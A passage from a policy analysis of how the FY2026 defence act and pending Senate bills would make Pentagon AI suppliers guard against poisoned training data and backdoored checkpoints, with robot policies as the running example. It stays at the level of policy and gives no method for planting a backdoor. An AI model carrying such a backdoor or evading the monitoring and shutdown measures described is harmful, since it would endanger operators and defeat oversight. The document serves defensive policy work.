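| 1533 | A standard framework for assessing AI models | Names neither, but requires security standards and documentation of development | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |

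Data poisoning appears by name only in section 1513 of the act, although both the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* place it in section 1512. The difference matters because section 1513 set no date for its framework, whereas section 1512 set one for its policy. The Pentagon could still cover poisoned data in the section 1512 policy as a type of supply chain attack.

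Section 1513 has the broadest reach, applying to any AI system the department acquires, along with the system's weights, training data, source code and evaluation software. It would cover a robot policy and its training demonstrations. The duties fall on companies with an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host the system. A hobbyist who uploads recordings to a public website has no such agreement, so the contractor that uses the recordings would have to manage the risk.

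The framework must also prioritize the most capable AI systems, which hackers would most want to steal or alter. A small policy for a robot arm may receive low priority even if a backdoor in it could injure someone.

Congress wants the framework to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how defence contractors protect certain sensitive data. The Pentagon must then put the requirements into its contract rules or take similar action. This could be slow. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC itself began with the 2020 defence act and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025.

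The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of security against slower AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect it to lean towards speed. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which the defence secretary wrote that "speed wins".

Section 1533 comes closest to requiring an examination of the model itself. A team under the department's chief AI officer must set standards for performance, testing and security, and decide what developers have to document. Congress did not say whether that documentation should include training data, and it set no pass mark. The team can also accept assessments by other federal agencies, so that each buyer would not have to repeat them.

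The duty to assess existing systems covers only "major" ones. A major system is used by at least 500 people in the department each year, is connected to an important information system, and supports the department's operations or functions. A bomb-disposal robot with 60 trained operators would have too few users to qualify, however dangerous its failure. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The team's guidelines for future purchases set no minimum number of users, so they might still apply to the robot.

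### What the Pentagon had issued by December 2026

A brief search found no published policy under section 1512, and no framework or contract rule under section 1513, by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have finished some of this work without publishing it, since the act requires it to report to Congress, not the public. The assessment framework under section 1533 was not yet due.

Other AI procurement work moved faster. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. In October the Pentagon's contracting office issued guidance on AI purchases, but Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that it was meant to support the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and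 "ideological neutrality".

### What the pending bills would add

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026, would require suppliers of frontier AI models to report security incidents to the Pentagon. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report after discovering that someone had poisoned training data or altered a checkpoint without permission, and seven days after discovering a material backdoor or other weakness. Each report would have to state, as far as the supplier knew, whether anyone had changed the weights or training data. The Pentagon would add the reporting requirement to existing contracts as well as new ones.

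The reporting duty would probably not cover most robot policies. The bill defines a frontier model as a large-scale model that the defence secretary designates as significant for national security, so a robotics company would have to report only if its model were designated. The duty also starts only after a discovery and doesn't require suppliers to look for backdoors. Its main benefit would be to warn the department about other systems built on the same data or checkpoint.

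Another part of the bill fits robots better. A senior official would have to approve any "high-consequence" use of AI before deployment. Autonomous weapons would count automatically, and the secretary could add other uses that carry a material risk of death or serious injury. The department would first have to test the system under realistic conditions, including attacks where feasible, and set up logging, continuous monitoring, fallback plans and a way for operators to shut it down. These measures could limit the harm from an undetected backdoor.

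Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill in October, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose who can access their model weights and training, report sabotage, and certify every 90 days that the information they had provided was still accurate. The threshold fits the large AI laboratories, four of which signed contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, but would exclude most robotics start-ups.

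The next annual defence act could also include new rules. A House subcommittee's draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, included a Pentagon programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A later text dated 8 December 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists a pilot programme on automated tools for securing the data of AI systems.

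### How the duties compare with chip accreditation

DMEA accredits a chip supplier's people and processes before the Pentagon relies on that supplier. Section 1513 would probably work similarly if the Pentagon builds it into CMMC, because an assessor would examine how a company protects its models and data. It would also have the same main weakness as accreditation, because a company could guard a checkpoint well without knowing it contained a backdoor. Section 1533 is closer to the evidence-based assurance the Pentagon now allows for chips, because it calls for tests and development records of a particular model. S. 4656 would add incident reports.

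The chip rules are much further along than the AI rules. The Pentagon has a list of accredited chip suppliers and an instruction that sets out when to use them, while most of the AI duties depend on documents it has yet to publish. Section 1532 of the act bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, unless the secretary grants a waiver. Like chip accreditation, this ban is a judgement about suppliers, but it gives no positive reason to trust the remaining ones.

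No organisation appears to accredit suppliers of robot demonstrations or checkpoints. A company can obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers the company's management system, not any particular dataset or set of weights.

None of the three sections mentions robots either. The closest existing rule is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which normally requires senior officials to approve a weapon before development and again before use. It would not apply to a warehouse robot or a laboratory arm. The defence act binds only the Pentagon and its contractors, so a civilian company that buys the same checkpoint would benefit only if suppliers met the military requirements for all their customers. Crowell & Moring thinks this could happen because the Pentagon buys so much.
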